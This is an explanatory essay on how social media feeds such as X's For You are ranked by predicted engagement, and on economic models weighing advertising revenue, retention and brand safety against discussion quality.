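# Engagement-optimised ranking and the conflict between platform revenue and discussion quality

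## How a feed is ranked and who sets its goal

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) let people read and post for free, and earn most of their money by showing advertisements among the posts. People post far more than anyone could read, so each platform runs a ranking system, which is software that picks a few dozen posts for a user and puts them in order. This list is the user's feed. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) notes that people on Instagram were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds before the company began to rank them.

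Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. A model estimates how likely a user is to react to each post, and the posts with the highest estimates go to the top. Posts that draw reactions often don't inform people, and some lead to bad discussion. Some critics trace this to advertising itself. Others reply that poor posts eventually drive users away, so a company that plans for the long term has its own reasons to rank for quality. Some researchers want to train ranking models on what users think of a post after reflection, but sceptics answer that the model's owner would still choose its goal.

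People on different sides of this dispute use the same words for different quantities. The definitions here mostly follow *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent watching. Retention is how reliably users come back, which companies measure by daily active users or sessions. A quality score rates an item on a scale with a clear better and worse end, such as informativeness or toxicity, and is the same for every viewer. These scores come from paid raters, classifiers or fixed rules.

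Discussion quality is how accurate, informative, reasoned and civil posts and comments are. It has no single agreed measure, and a quality score measures only part of it. For example, a toxicity classifier can give a polite false comment the same score as a polite true one.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X gives the clearest view of how a feed is ranked because it publishes its code. On 13 August 2026 it released a much larger version that covers For You, the default feed, including its filters and the weight given to each signal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, traces a single request from start to finish. The blogger is an outsider and may have made mistakes, but the figures match those in *X published the real rules of reach*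 (Foreground Digital, 2026), where a marketing studio copied the weights from the same release.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, finds posts from other accounts by turning the user's history and each available post into lists of numbers, then retrieving the posts that best fit the user. One model ranks the posts from both components. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), which accompanied the code in May, this model is a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the company's Grok-1.

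For every candidate post, the model then makes about sixty separate predictions. These include how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. None of these predictions estimates the post's quality.

The value function turns the predictions into one number. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

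score = (weight for a like × chance of a like) + (weight for a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X gives a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. X multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a given viewer will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports the post already has, so a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5) is wrong.

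X then adjusts the summed scores. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. An author's second post in the batch keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later posts keep progressively less, but never below 25%. X can also move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place to find out how people respond to it.

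The system selects the top 50 posts and checks them against visibility rules, which allow a post, hide it behind a warning or drop it. The rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which face 26 additional checks. The feed shows 35 of the 50 posts, and the extra 15 allow for those removed by filtering.

Advertisements are added last and can change the order of posts again. The default program for inserting them separates the ranked posts into those that are safe for brands and those that are not, then rearranges them so that each advertisement appears next to suitable posts. At this stage, a commercial aim directly affects the feed, after the posts have already been ranked using predictions.

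### Two posts and a handful of weights

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Post A is a hostile remark about a political opponent. Post B explains how a disputed bill would work. The model's predictions for one user and a quality score for each post are as follows.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
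| Post A (jab) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Post B (explainer) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Suppose the company sets the weights at 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 5 for a share. Post A, the jab, scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.55, and post B, the explainer, scores 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.21. The jab ranks first, and most of its score comes from comments. If only likes counted, the explainer would rank first. Changing the weights can change the order even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to favour comments and reshares.

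If the company adds the quality score to the sum with a weight *q*, post A scores 0.55 + 0.2*q* and post B scores 0.21 + 0.8*q*. B overtakes A once 0.6*q* exceeds 0.34, or when *q* is above about 0.57. For every thousand users who see the explainer (B) instead of the jab (A), the company can expect 10 more likes, 30 fewer comments and 10 fewer shares.

X's actual weights give the same order. Counting comments as replies and shares as reposts, the jab scores 0.245 and the explainer 0.09. But X also gives predicted reports a weight of −234, so the explainer ranks higher if the predicted chance that this user will report the jab is just 0.07 percentage points above the chance for the explainer. Negative feedback can therefore partly substitute for a quality score. But the prediction is specific to each user. A user who enjoys seeing the opponent insulted is unlikely to report the insult, so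 the jab stays on top in that user's feed, whereas a true quality score would lower the jab's score in everyone's feed.

### What ranking does for revenue

What a company gives up when it forgoes those comments depends on how attention becomes money. The revenue of a platform that lives on advertising is a product of four factors:

revenue = users × time per user × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

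Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, 26% more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that (EconoTimes, *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth*, 2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of the company's apps each day, up 3% (杨, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, DoNews, 2026). Advertising revenue was therefore about $17 per daily user for the quarter, or 19 cents a day.

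Meta's headline figures combine users, time and advertisements per minute into one count, ad impressions, the number of times an advertisement appeared on someone's screen. Impressions rose 10% and the average price per advertisement rose 14%. Compounded, these increases account for the growth in revenue, within rounding. Daily users grew by only 3%, so the average user must have seen roughly 7% more advertisements, because they stayed longer, Meta showed more advertisements per minute, or both. For the previous quarter, Meta (2026) reported that impressions had instead grown faster than prices, by 14% against 12%.

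Ranking most directly affects how much time each user spends on the platform. For years from 2016, Twitter kept a group of users on a feed sorted by time of posting, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which that group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of predicting engagement, because the ordinary feed's ranking also used many other terms. Ranking also affects the number of users, more slowly, through retention. How many advertisements to show per minute is mostly a separate decision. Advertisement prices depend mainly on what advertisers will bid, though a feed that keeps advertisements away from ugly posts may raise them.

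If the density and price of advertisements stayed the same, a 1% fall in time spent would cost Meta about $630 million a quarter, which is why companies track time spent so closely. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, since advertisers competing for fewer slots would push the price up. Discussion quality can affect revenue only by changing one of the four factors, for instance if users tire of bad discussion and leave.

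### Four things a company can maximise

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that companies have no good way to measure how showing a user one post affects long-term revenue or loyalty, but they can see immediately whether the user engaged with it. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy for their larger goals. Developers know the proxy is imperfect and combine it with other terms in the ranking formula.

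Saying that a platform "maximises engagement" can therefore mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objective. Companies seldom publish who approves the objective at each level, so the right-hand column below gives the usual division of labour, which will not fit every firm.

| Level | What it settles | Typical metrics | Time span | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
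| Company goals | What the whole company or a team is working towards | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Open-ended | Senior leadership, within what the owners want |
| Holdout goals | Whether a team's changes, taken together, did any good | Change in daily active users, impressions and quality against users who did not get the changes | 6 to 12 months | Leadership and heads of teams |
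| Launch tests | Whether to release one change | Change in clicks, impressions and quality | 1 to 2 weeks | The product team and its managers |
| Value-function weights | Which post comes first for one user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality | Each time the feed loads | Engineers set the weights and a model supplies the predictions |

A holdout is a group of users the company keeps on an older or reduced version of the ranking so it can see long-run effects that a two-week test would miss.

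Goals set at different levels of one company can conflict. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* describes how individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention. In 2012, for example, YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, so the change would have failed a launch test that measured only clicks, but retention rose in the long run.

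Cunningham and colleagues report that companies have no agreed method for finding the weights that produce the most retention. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Records of past behaviour are plentiful but misleading, because users who comment a lot differ from other users in many ways besides commenting. The workshop's participants did have rules of thumb, for example that actions which take effort, such as writing a long comment, tend to be more strongly associated with retention than easy ones. The people setting the weights therefore rely a lot on judgement, which can be influenced by whatever they are under pressure to deliver.

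The four levels also narrow a long-running dispute about what platforms aim for. Arcamona and colleagues, several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the platform for as long as possible and that its goal is "user value", which it judges from surveys, research and activity. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Still, a company could sincerely hold that goal at the top level while its value function consisted mostly of predicted likes and watch time. The real test is whether the company launches a change that would raise user value but cut time spent.

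### What X's published code leaves out

Twitter first published its ranking formula in 2023, before it was renamed X. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan highlighted the high weight on predicted negative feedback and warned that platforms often adjust such weights. The file had already changed once by the time he wrote. According to the software vendor PostEverywhere, a like had a weight of 0.5 in 2023, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. The August 2026 weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

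A smaller weight on replies could mean only that the new model predicts more of them, not that X now values them less. According to a comment in the newer code, which Foreground Digital and the blogger both point out, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens, since a rare action needs a large multiplier to affect the ranking noticeably. X does not publish the two parts separately.

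On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that recommends ordinary posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The first release came on 20 January. Researchers told Engadget that it was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). In July, Musk promised to release the entire codebase once a security review was complete. He also said outside reviewers would confirm that the running system matched the published code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

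The August release partly addresses the researchers' complaint, because it contains working weights and filter rules and outsiders can run some of the components. X also began offering frequent posters a file showing which labels its systems had put on their accounts or posts. But the announcement, as Slashdot reports it, includes no results from outside reviewers, so the public has to rely on X's claim that this is the code it runs. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* covers where the system places advertisements but not how X chooses or prices them.

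Foreground Digital lists twenty weights, and none of them applies to a quality score or to users' survey answers. The list is incomplete, however, because the model makes about sixty predictions and many are left out. Spam and abuse classifiers also affect which posts a user can see, but they mainly filter posts out, and a post that passes gets no extra credit for being informative.

The larger gap is that the code covers only the lowest of the four levels. It includes a switch for withholding a fixed share of posts from viewers as an experiment, but the published setting is zero. The best-documented change in the release is a bonus that raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. The blogger explains when the bonus applies and how large it is, but gives no test result to support it. The weight alone doesn't show whether X found that such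 conversations bring people back or an executive simply wanted more of them.

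## The view that advertising pulls ranking away from quality

Critics of the industry think it is obvious that X and its rivals rank posts for attention because advertisers pay for it, and that the posts that hold attention are often bad. This argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately. They concern who the customer is, why people look at things they would rather have skipped, how writers respond to ranking, and how one person's likes and shares affect everyone else's feed. Economists and computer scientists have modelled each of these, and their models differ on how much advertising is to blame.

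### The advertiser is the customer

The warning that advertising biases ranking is older than social media. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes Google, a prototype the two had built as doctoral students at Stanford. In an appendix, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

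They thought part of the trouble was that advertisers care what the results contain. When someone searched their prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The study ranked high because the engine judged importance by the links between pages. A company selling phone advertisements would have struggled to defend that result to its advertisers.

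Bad results can also make money directly. Brin and Page noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when they searched for its name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. If the results had been better, the airline would not have needed the advertisement, and the search engine might have lost the revenue.

Brin and Page didn't think the conflict was total. Some advertisers with a new product, or who want people to switch brands, would pay however good the results were. They worried most about bias that nobody notices, such as a small ranking boost for friendly companies, because even experts find it hard to judge a search engine. The conflict would therefore disappear if users could tell good results from bad and left when the results got worse. Brin and Page doubted that users could tell. They called for a competitive search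 engine that was transparent and run by academics, but Google became one of the world's largest sellers of advertising.

The worry about content is somewhat weaker for social feeds, because an advertiser on Instagram seldom minds which posts a user sees, as long as its ad doesn't appear next to an embarrassing one. The airline example applies better, because a platform that earns more the longer people stay has little to gain from helping them find what they came for and leave.

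In *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, Anderson and Coate (2005) model the general problem in commercial television and radio. Two channels can each carry one programme, which can be either of two types. A viewer's benefit from a programme falls with each advertisement, and is lower if the programme is not the viewer's favourite type. Viewers choose whatever leaves them best off, including switching off. Advertisers pay up to what they expect to earn from reaching one more viewer. A channel's income, like a platform's revenue, is the product of audience, advertisements and price, so viewers' enjoyment raises it only by getting them to watch and put up with the advertisements.

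Suppose advertisers pay a channel a total of 10 cents per viewer, and a programme costs $150,000 to make. A documentary would draw a million people who would each have paid $2 to see it. A quiz show would draw two million who would each have paid 20 cents. The documentary is worth $2 million to its audience but would earn only $100,000, so no channel makes it. The quiz show is worth $400,000 to its audience and would earn $200,000, so it goes on air. The conflict disappears if the programmes viewers value most also earn the most from advertisers. If advertisers paid 20 cents for each documentary viewer, perhaps because those viewers were richer, a channel would make the documentary as well.

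So far this supports the critics, and in one draft of the paper Anderson and Coate warn that the money may go into programmes "of the wrong type". But their full results show that a commercial system can carry too many or too few advertisements, and too much or too little programming. They note in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, an earlier version, that the market therefore comes close to the efficient outcome for some values of the inputs. Charging viewers can even make society worse off. A programme costs no more to broadcast when one more person watches, so a price that turns people away can be wasteful. Because advertisements annoy viewers, making advertisers pay for access works a little like a tax on the annoyance.

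The model supports a narrower claim than the critics' slogan. A platform funded by advertising doesn't care how much people value their time on it, as long as they stay. That alone doesn't give it a reason to prefer the jab to the explainer. In Anderson and Coate's model, viewers know what is on and choose what they like best, so their attention is at least some guide to what they value.

### People watch more than they want to

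*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops the assumption that people choose what they like best. It models a company that cares only about its users' happiness but can observe only how long they stay.

Each user in the model consists of two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts to the post in front of it and a reflective self that looks ahead. Posts arrive one at a time. Four quantities settle what happens:

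- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one post takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next post without even considering leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", as with potato chips.

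A session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and each post is worth *v* − *W*. After that the reflective self is done, but it can get away only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each of them costs the user *W*. So:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

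The reflective self knows all this in advance and never opens the app if the welfare figure is negative. In an example with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the company makes its posts increasingly moreish without making them better.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts per session | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

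As moreishness rises in this example, sessions triple in length while the user's welfare falls from 4 to zero. If it rises any further, the user stops using the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the setting where the user's welfare is zero.

The company can't foresee the problem from its session data. Suppose it had kept *p* at 0 and published posts that held the reflective self's interest for longer, so that *q* rose to 0.8. The average session would have lasted 5 posts, the same as at *p* = 0.75, but the user's welfare would have been 10 instead of 1. A launch test that measured only time spent would give the two changes the same score.

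Some moreishness can benefit the user. If posts that hook people are also somewhat better, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, welfare rises with *p* at first and peaks at about *p* = 0.29, where sessions last 2.4 posts. A company that maximises session length will raise *p* further, to 0.85, where sessions last 7.7 posts and welfare is back at zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the feed with the longest sessions can differ from the feed with the highest welfare for only two reasons. The posts in the first feed may be more moreish, or they may take longer to satisfy the user while each gives less, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second reason also fits Brin and Page's airline example, in which people stay because they haven't yet got what they came for.

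The conflict nearly disappears if no post is very moreish and all posts have roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues bound the user's loss from maximising engagement. If moreishness (*p*) never exceeds 0.05, post values stay within 0.1 of 3 and sessions on the best feed last about two posts, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a possible welfare of around 4. Whether any real feed meets these conditions is an empirical question, but a feed that mixes science videos with celebrity gossip probably doesn't.

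The model assumes that the reflective self foresees how long it will get stuck and stays away if the visit isn't worth it, so on average nobody in the model ends up worse off than without the app. This favours the platforms, because real people may misjudge how long they will get stuck and fare worse. The model also treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real preferences and gives the impulsive self's pleasure no weight, which favours the critics. That choice is as much moral as psychological, and a defender of engagement ranking could reject it.

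*v* is only the value to this user. Someone may, on reflection, greatly value an hour of false stories about a politician they dislike, and that hour would count as a success in the model.

### Creators learn what travels

Up to here the posts have been given and the company has only chosen among them. But people who want an audience write for the ranking. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, treat this as a game. Two or more creators each make one post and decide how much quality to put into it and how much clickbait, meaning any trick that raises engagement while making the post worse for the reader. Each creator wants to be the one the platform recommends. In their simplest version:

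engagement = quality + clickbait

reader's welfare = baseline + quality − clickbait/tolerance

creator's cost = quality + *γ* × clickbait, where *γ* is less than 1

Readers refuse any post that offers them negative welfare, so the platform recommends the post with the most engagement among the rest. Since *γ* is below 1, creators can raise engagement with less effort through clickbait than through quality. But clickbait also drives readers away, so creators have to add enough quality to keep them.

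This implies that if all readers are alike and clickbait costs something, a post with more clickbait always has at least as much quality as a post with less. The best-researched articles would then carry the most lurid headlines, because the research makes readers willing to put up with the headline.

Their formulas can be run for a small case with two creators, a tolerance of 1, a baseline of 0.5 and *γ* = 0.1. Each figure is an average over the posts people see.

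| How the platform ranks | Quality | Clickbait | Engagement | Reader's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| By engagement | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.62 | below 0.001 |

Engagement ranking produces far higher quality than random recommendation, which gives creators no reason to make an effort. But creators also add clickbait until the reader is almost indifferent between reading and leaving, and the reader would have been better off with the low-effort posts that random recommendation produces. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever readers are alike and a post made without effort has positive value to them. If such a post has zero or negative value, readers get no net benefit from either system.

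The theorem that engagement ranking is worse than random recommendation assumes identical readers. With only two kinds of reader, Immorlica and colleagues construct some cases in which engagement ranking produces higher welfare than random recommendation and others in which it produces lower welfare. Quoting the theorem without its condition therefore overstates it.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that when readers are alike, the average quality of what people read falls as clickbait takes more effort to make. In the case above, raising *γ* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.56 to 0.28, because creators still need clickbait to win and now spend more of their effort on it. Engagement ranking matches quality ranking on this measure only when clickbait takes no effort. They conclude that platforms should publish their ranking formulas so that creators waste less effort on finding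 out how to game them, which would be a point in favour of X's code releases. But reader welfare can move in the opposite direction to quality. In the same case, welfare rises slightly, from 0.0004 to about 0.01, when clickbait takes more effort, and it is zero when clickbait takes none.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct a case in which clickbait takes no effort to make and there are a great many kinds of reader, whose tolerance for it varies widely. Under engagement ranking, each creator aims at one narrow group and puts in little effort because the expected audience is small. When readers are identical, ranking by engagement produces more engagement than ranking by quality, as in the table.

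The researchers looked for the link between clickbait and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed in their feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes (the correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed). This is weak support because the researchers used likes to measure quality, and the same correlation would appear if anger simply attracted likes.

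The conflict would vanish only if clickbait stopped being the easier way to raise engagement, or if the platform ranked by quality directly. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025) model the second case in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, with a platform that observes quality perfectly and aims only to sell advertisements. Because viewers leave a dull feed, the platform needs good posts and rewards their creators with attention. It shuts out the least able creators, and average quality rises.

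Chen and colleagues blame advertising for irrelevant posts and lost time, not for poor posts. To reward its top creators, the platform shows their posts to people who have no interest in the subject, and viewers spend more time on the platform than is good for them. Paying creators in money would remove the irrelevant posts, provided advertisements earn the platform more per unit of attention than creators think that attention is worth. Whether this model or that of Immorlica and colleagues fits a given platform depends largely on whether the platform can recognise quality. X looks closer to the model of Immorlica and colleagues, because its published ranking model doesn't estimate quality.

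### One user's share is another user's feed

In all the models so far, the people who lose out are viewers, readers or creators who take part in the exchange. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) examines how users affect one another. In its model, some question has a true answer, such as how well a vaccine works. Each user starts with a private estimate of the answer, and each news item reports one. Both kinds of estimate are scattered around the truth but right on average. Before clicking, a user can see only which side an item takes. After clicking, the user sees exactly what it reports and may then like or share it.

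The platform ranks items by popularity. A click counts 1, and a click followed by a like or share counts 1 + *η* (eta), where *η* is the extra weight on social interactions. Users tend to click on items near the top and on items from their own side.

The result then depends on who shares. Germano and colleagues assume that people share only items close to their own view, and that people with extreme views share more. In the simplest form of their formula, a user exactly in the middle never shares. The chance of being the sharing type is 39% for a user one standard deviation from the middle and 86% for a user two standard deviations out. They cite earlier research on Facebook in which political sharing followed this pattern but sharing of sport and entertainment did not.

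People at the extremes share extreme items, and the ranking moves those items up. Other people click on them because they are near the top, and some share them too, which moves them up further. Moderate items sink but don't disappear. Germano and colleagues prove that raising *η* increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation together. In their simulations, raising *η* from 0 to 100 moved the average item people read from 2.4 to 3.6 units away from the truth, and the gap between what the two sides read grew from 1.8 to 2.8.

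In this model, "misinformation" means the distance between what people read and the truth, and no item is a lie. "Polarisation" means a difference in what people read, rather than affective polarisation, which is the gap in warmth towards the two political sides. The proof relies on the simplifying assumption that an item's average rank falls linearly as its popularity rises. Simulations support this, but nobody has derived it in general.

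In this model, engagement and quality no longer conflict if moderates share as readily as extremists. Most people's estimates lie near the truth, so most shares then go to items near the truth, and a higher *η* raises engagement while reducing misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues suggest hotel reviews as an example, along with health information early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before it became political. The same formula can help people pool what they know about hotels and mislead them about elections, which makes it hard to condemn or defend engagement ranking as a whole.

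Personalisation partly changes the result. When each side's ranking gives less weight to the other side's clicks and shares, engagement and polarisation rise, but misinformation hardly changes.

For political news, a platform that cares only about engagement wants *η* as high as possible, while someone who cares only about reducing misinformation and polarisation wants it near zero. Germano and colleagues propose taxing the platform for every like and share, which would lead it to choose a lower *η* without anyone having to decide which posts are true.

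### Harm to the user and harm to others

Kleinberg and colleagues and Immorlica and colleagues measure harm by the user's own standard, so a user is harmed if they would, on reflection, have preferred a different feed or none. Germano and colleagues measure harm to third parties, meaning anyone other than the person whose reaction the ranking counted. In their model, this harm can occur even if nobody regrets anything. A committed partisan can click on an item, agree with it, share it and be satisfied, but this harms other people, who now find the item near the top of their own feeds. Third-party harm can also reach people who don't use the platform, such as the target of a rumour or a child whose parents read a misleading post about vaccines.

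The distinction matters because users who feel worse off can leave, as the user in the table does at *p* = 0.81, and the company then loses money. A third party who was never a customer can't put that pressure on the company. Asking users what they think of a post on reflection would also miss much of the harm to third parties, since someone may stand by an insult to an opponent after thinking it over for a week. The hostile remark in the earlier example might do both kinds of harm, by wasting its reader's evening and starting a bad argument underneath.

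### What would remain without advertising

Only the first of the four mechanisms depends on advertisers. If users paid for the service, nobody would have a reason to hide the airline's home page to sell the airline an advertisement, and a documentary that a million people valued at $2 each could get made. The main motive for the viral irrelevance that Chen and colleagues describe would also disappear.

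The company in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no profit motive. It errs by reading long sessions as a sign of happy users, and a charity or a public broadcaster could make the same mistake. Creators will bait readers on any platform that ranks by engagement, as long as they value being seen. In Germano and colleagues' model, the platform seeks clicks and shares, and there are no advertisers. They mention advertisers only as a possible restraint, since companies that dislike appearing beside extreme content might push *η* down somewhat, and removing advertising would also remove that pressure.

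Advertising does give a company a reason to keep ranking by engagement after it learns that this makes users worse off. Suppose the well-meaning company in the table finds out that its users, at *p* = 0.8, get nothing from their six posts a session. It can move to *p* = 0, which raises their welfare to 4, and be pleased with the result. If a company that shows an advertisement after every few posts makes the same change, its sessions fall from six posts to two, and it loses two thirds of its advertising space unless happier users come back more often. A company funded by subscriptions has no advertising space to lose and has happier customers to charge. But some subscription services still rank by engagement, because the people who watch most are often the ones who renew.

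## The view that quality pays in the long run

If a company makes its feed less compelling and its sessions fall from six posts to two, it needs users to open the app three times as often to break even. Few changes to a feed could have that large an effect. But people who think quality pays need only a weaker claim, that bad posts drive away users, advertisers or staff, and that these losses eventually outweigh the extra attention the posts attract.

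### A small gain in retention is worth a lot

Cunningham, a data scientist who has worked at both Facebook and Twitter, reports that company leaders would trade a lot of engagement for a little retention. A hypothetical example shows why this can make sense. Suppose a platform loses 2% of its users every month and replaces them with a fixed number of newcomers. A better feed cuts the monthly loss to 1.9%, but each user spends 2% less time on it. The number of users gradually rises until it is 5.3% higher. If revenue follows total time spent, it drops by 2% at once and is still 0.9% down after a year. It returns to its original level after about 26 months and ends up about 3% higher.

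A two-week launch test would show almost only the loss. After a year, comparison with a holdout group would show 1.1% more users and 0.9% less total time spent, so a leader who judged the change by daily users would keep it, while one who judged it by revenue might drop it. Tests of quality ranking at YouTube and Facebook roughly followed this pattern, with less activity at first and more later.

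Cunningham argues that quality keeps people coming back because clickbait, spam, scams and misleading headlines get a reaction but leave the user with a poor experience. Platforms have found that they retain more users when they combine predictions of engagement with predictions of quality. Retention can depend on both, even though engagement tends to rise with retention and fall with quality. Suppose a post's effect on retention is the sum of its engagement and quality scores. An honest article that scores 8 for engagement and 6 for quality totals 14, while a misleading headline that scores 10 and 1 totals 11, so the honest article does more for retention even though ranking by engagement alone would put it second.

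The retention argument can also persuade a company's engineers who object to judging quality, since they can still accept a quality score if it brings users back. In a passage quoted by the software vendor Glide Publishing Platform, Cunningham writes that "hard-headed engineers" often think that users reveal their preferences by engaging and that judging quality is paternalistic.

Companies have also made this case in public. In *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016), Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, wrote that the company showed people what they most wanted to see because this was right and also "good for our business". He added that people leave dissatisfied if the ranking is wrong. Pinterest warned, in a statement reported by Social Media Today, that ranking purely for engagement can promote clickbait and even harmful posts. Arcamona and colleagues argue that a company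 that wants its platform to last has to consider more than engagement.

These statements are weak evidence of the companies' motives. Cunningham observes that platforms attract criticism whenever they openly judge content, especially political content, so they prefer to justify their decisions by citing retention or what users want. A company that demoted a post to please a regulator would have reason to give the same explanation.

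Better evidence comes from a test at Meta. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a video feed in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers were a better predictor of whether people came back the next day than likes and other engagement, or than answers to the question "Was this video worth your time?" The team then trained a model to predict the answers and used it to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day experiment, engagement, retention and content quality all rose.

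So quality and the company's interest don't entirely conflict, at least over two weeks. But people often intend to come back for things they don't rate very highly. The correlation between whether people intended to come back and whether they found something worthwhile was 0.63. It averaged 0.69 for subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself, and 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion.

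### Some bad posts bring people back

Some of the posts critics worry about most don't drive users away, which is a bigger problem for the retention argument. Cunningham separates low-quality posts from "sensitive" ones, which include nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech. Sensitive posts tend to raise both engagement and retention. Platforms have asked users directly about these posts, hoping for a reason to show fewer, but often found that users felt fairly positive about them.

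A company that cares only about retention would therefore demote a misleading headline and keep the hostile remark about a political opponent. In Cunningham's account, platforms want to limit sensitive content because of pressure from advertisers, the media, app stores, politicians and regulators, as well as from their own employees and investors. Of these groups, advertisers affect revenue most directly.

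### What advertisers pay to avoid

Advertisers don't want the public to associate their brands with offensive or disturbing material, a concern they call brand safety, and they sometimes act on it. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, classed the platform as high-risk, and Balenciaga and other luxury brands paused their advertising or left. YouTube lost advertisers in a similar way in 2018.

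Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, model how far this pressure goes. Their platform hosts a fixed amount of safe material and some legal but "unsafe" material, and decides how much of the unsafe material to remove and what to charge advertisers. In the simplest version:

user's benefit = *u* + *φ* × unsafe material − *γ* × advertisements

advertiser's profit = *r* × users − *λ* × unsafe material − price of the advertisement

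Here *u* is the value of the safe material and *γ* (gamma) is the annoyance caused by each advertisement. The term *φ* (phi) is positive if users like unsafe material and negative if they dislike it. An advertiser earns *r* in revenue from each user, and *λ* (lambda) is the damage to the advertiser's reputation.

Removing some unsafe material spares each advertiser a loss proportional to *λ*. If users like the material, removing it also drives some of them away, which costs the advertiser an amount proportional to *rφ*. The platform therefore removes nothing unless *λ* is greater than *rφ*. Advertisers may hate the material and still pay to appear on the platform to reach its audience.

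Above that threshold, the result depends on what moderation costs. The table applies the formula to the values Madio and Quinn use in their charts, for users who mildly like unsafe material.

| Damage to advertisers (*λ*) | Unsafe material removed if moderation is cheap | Unsafe material removed if moderation is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 12% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 12% |
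| 0.8 | 100% | 5% |

When moderation is cheap, the platform removes more content as advertisers become more nervous. When moderation is expensive, it does so only up to a point. Winning back very nervous advertisers would cost too much, so the platform lowers its ad prices and removes less.

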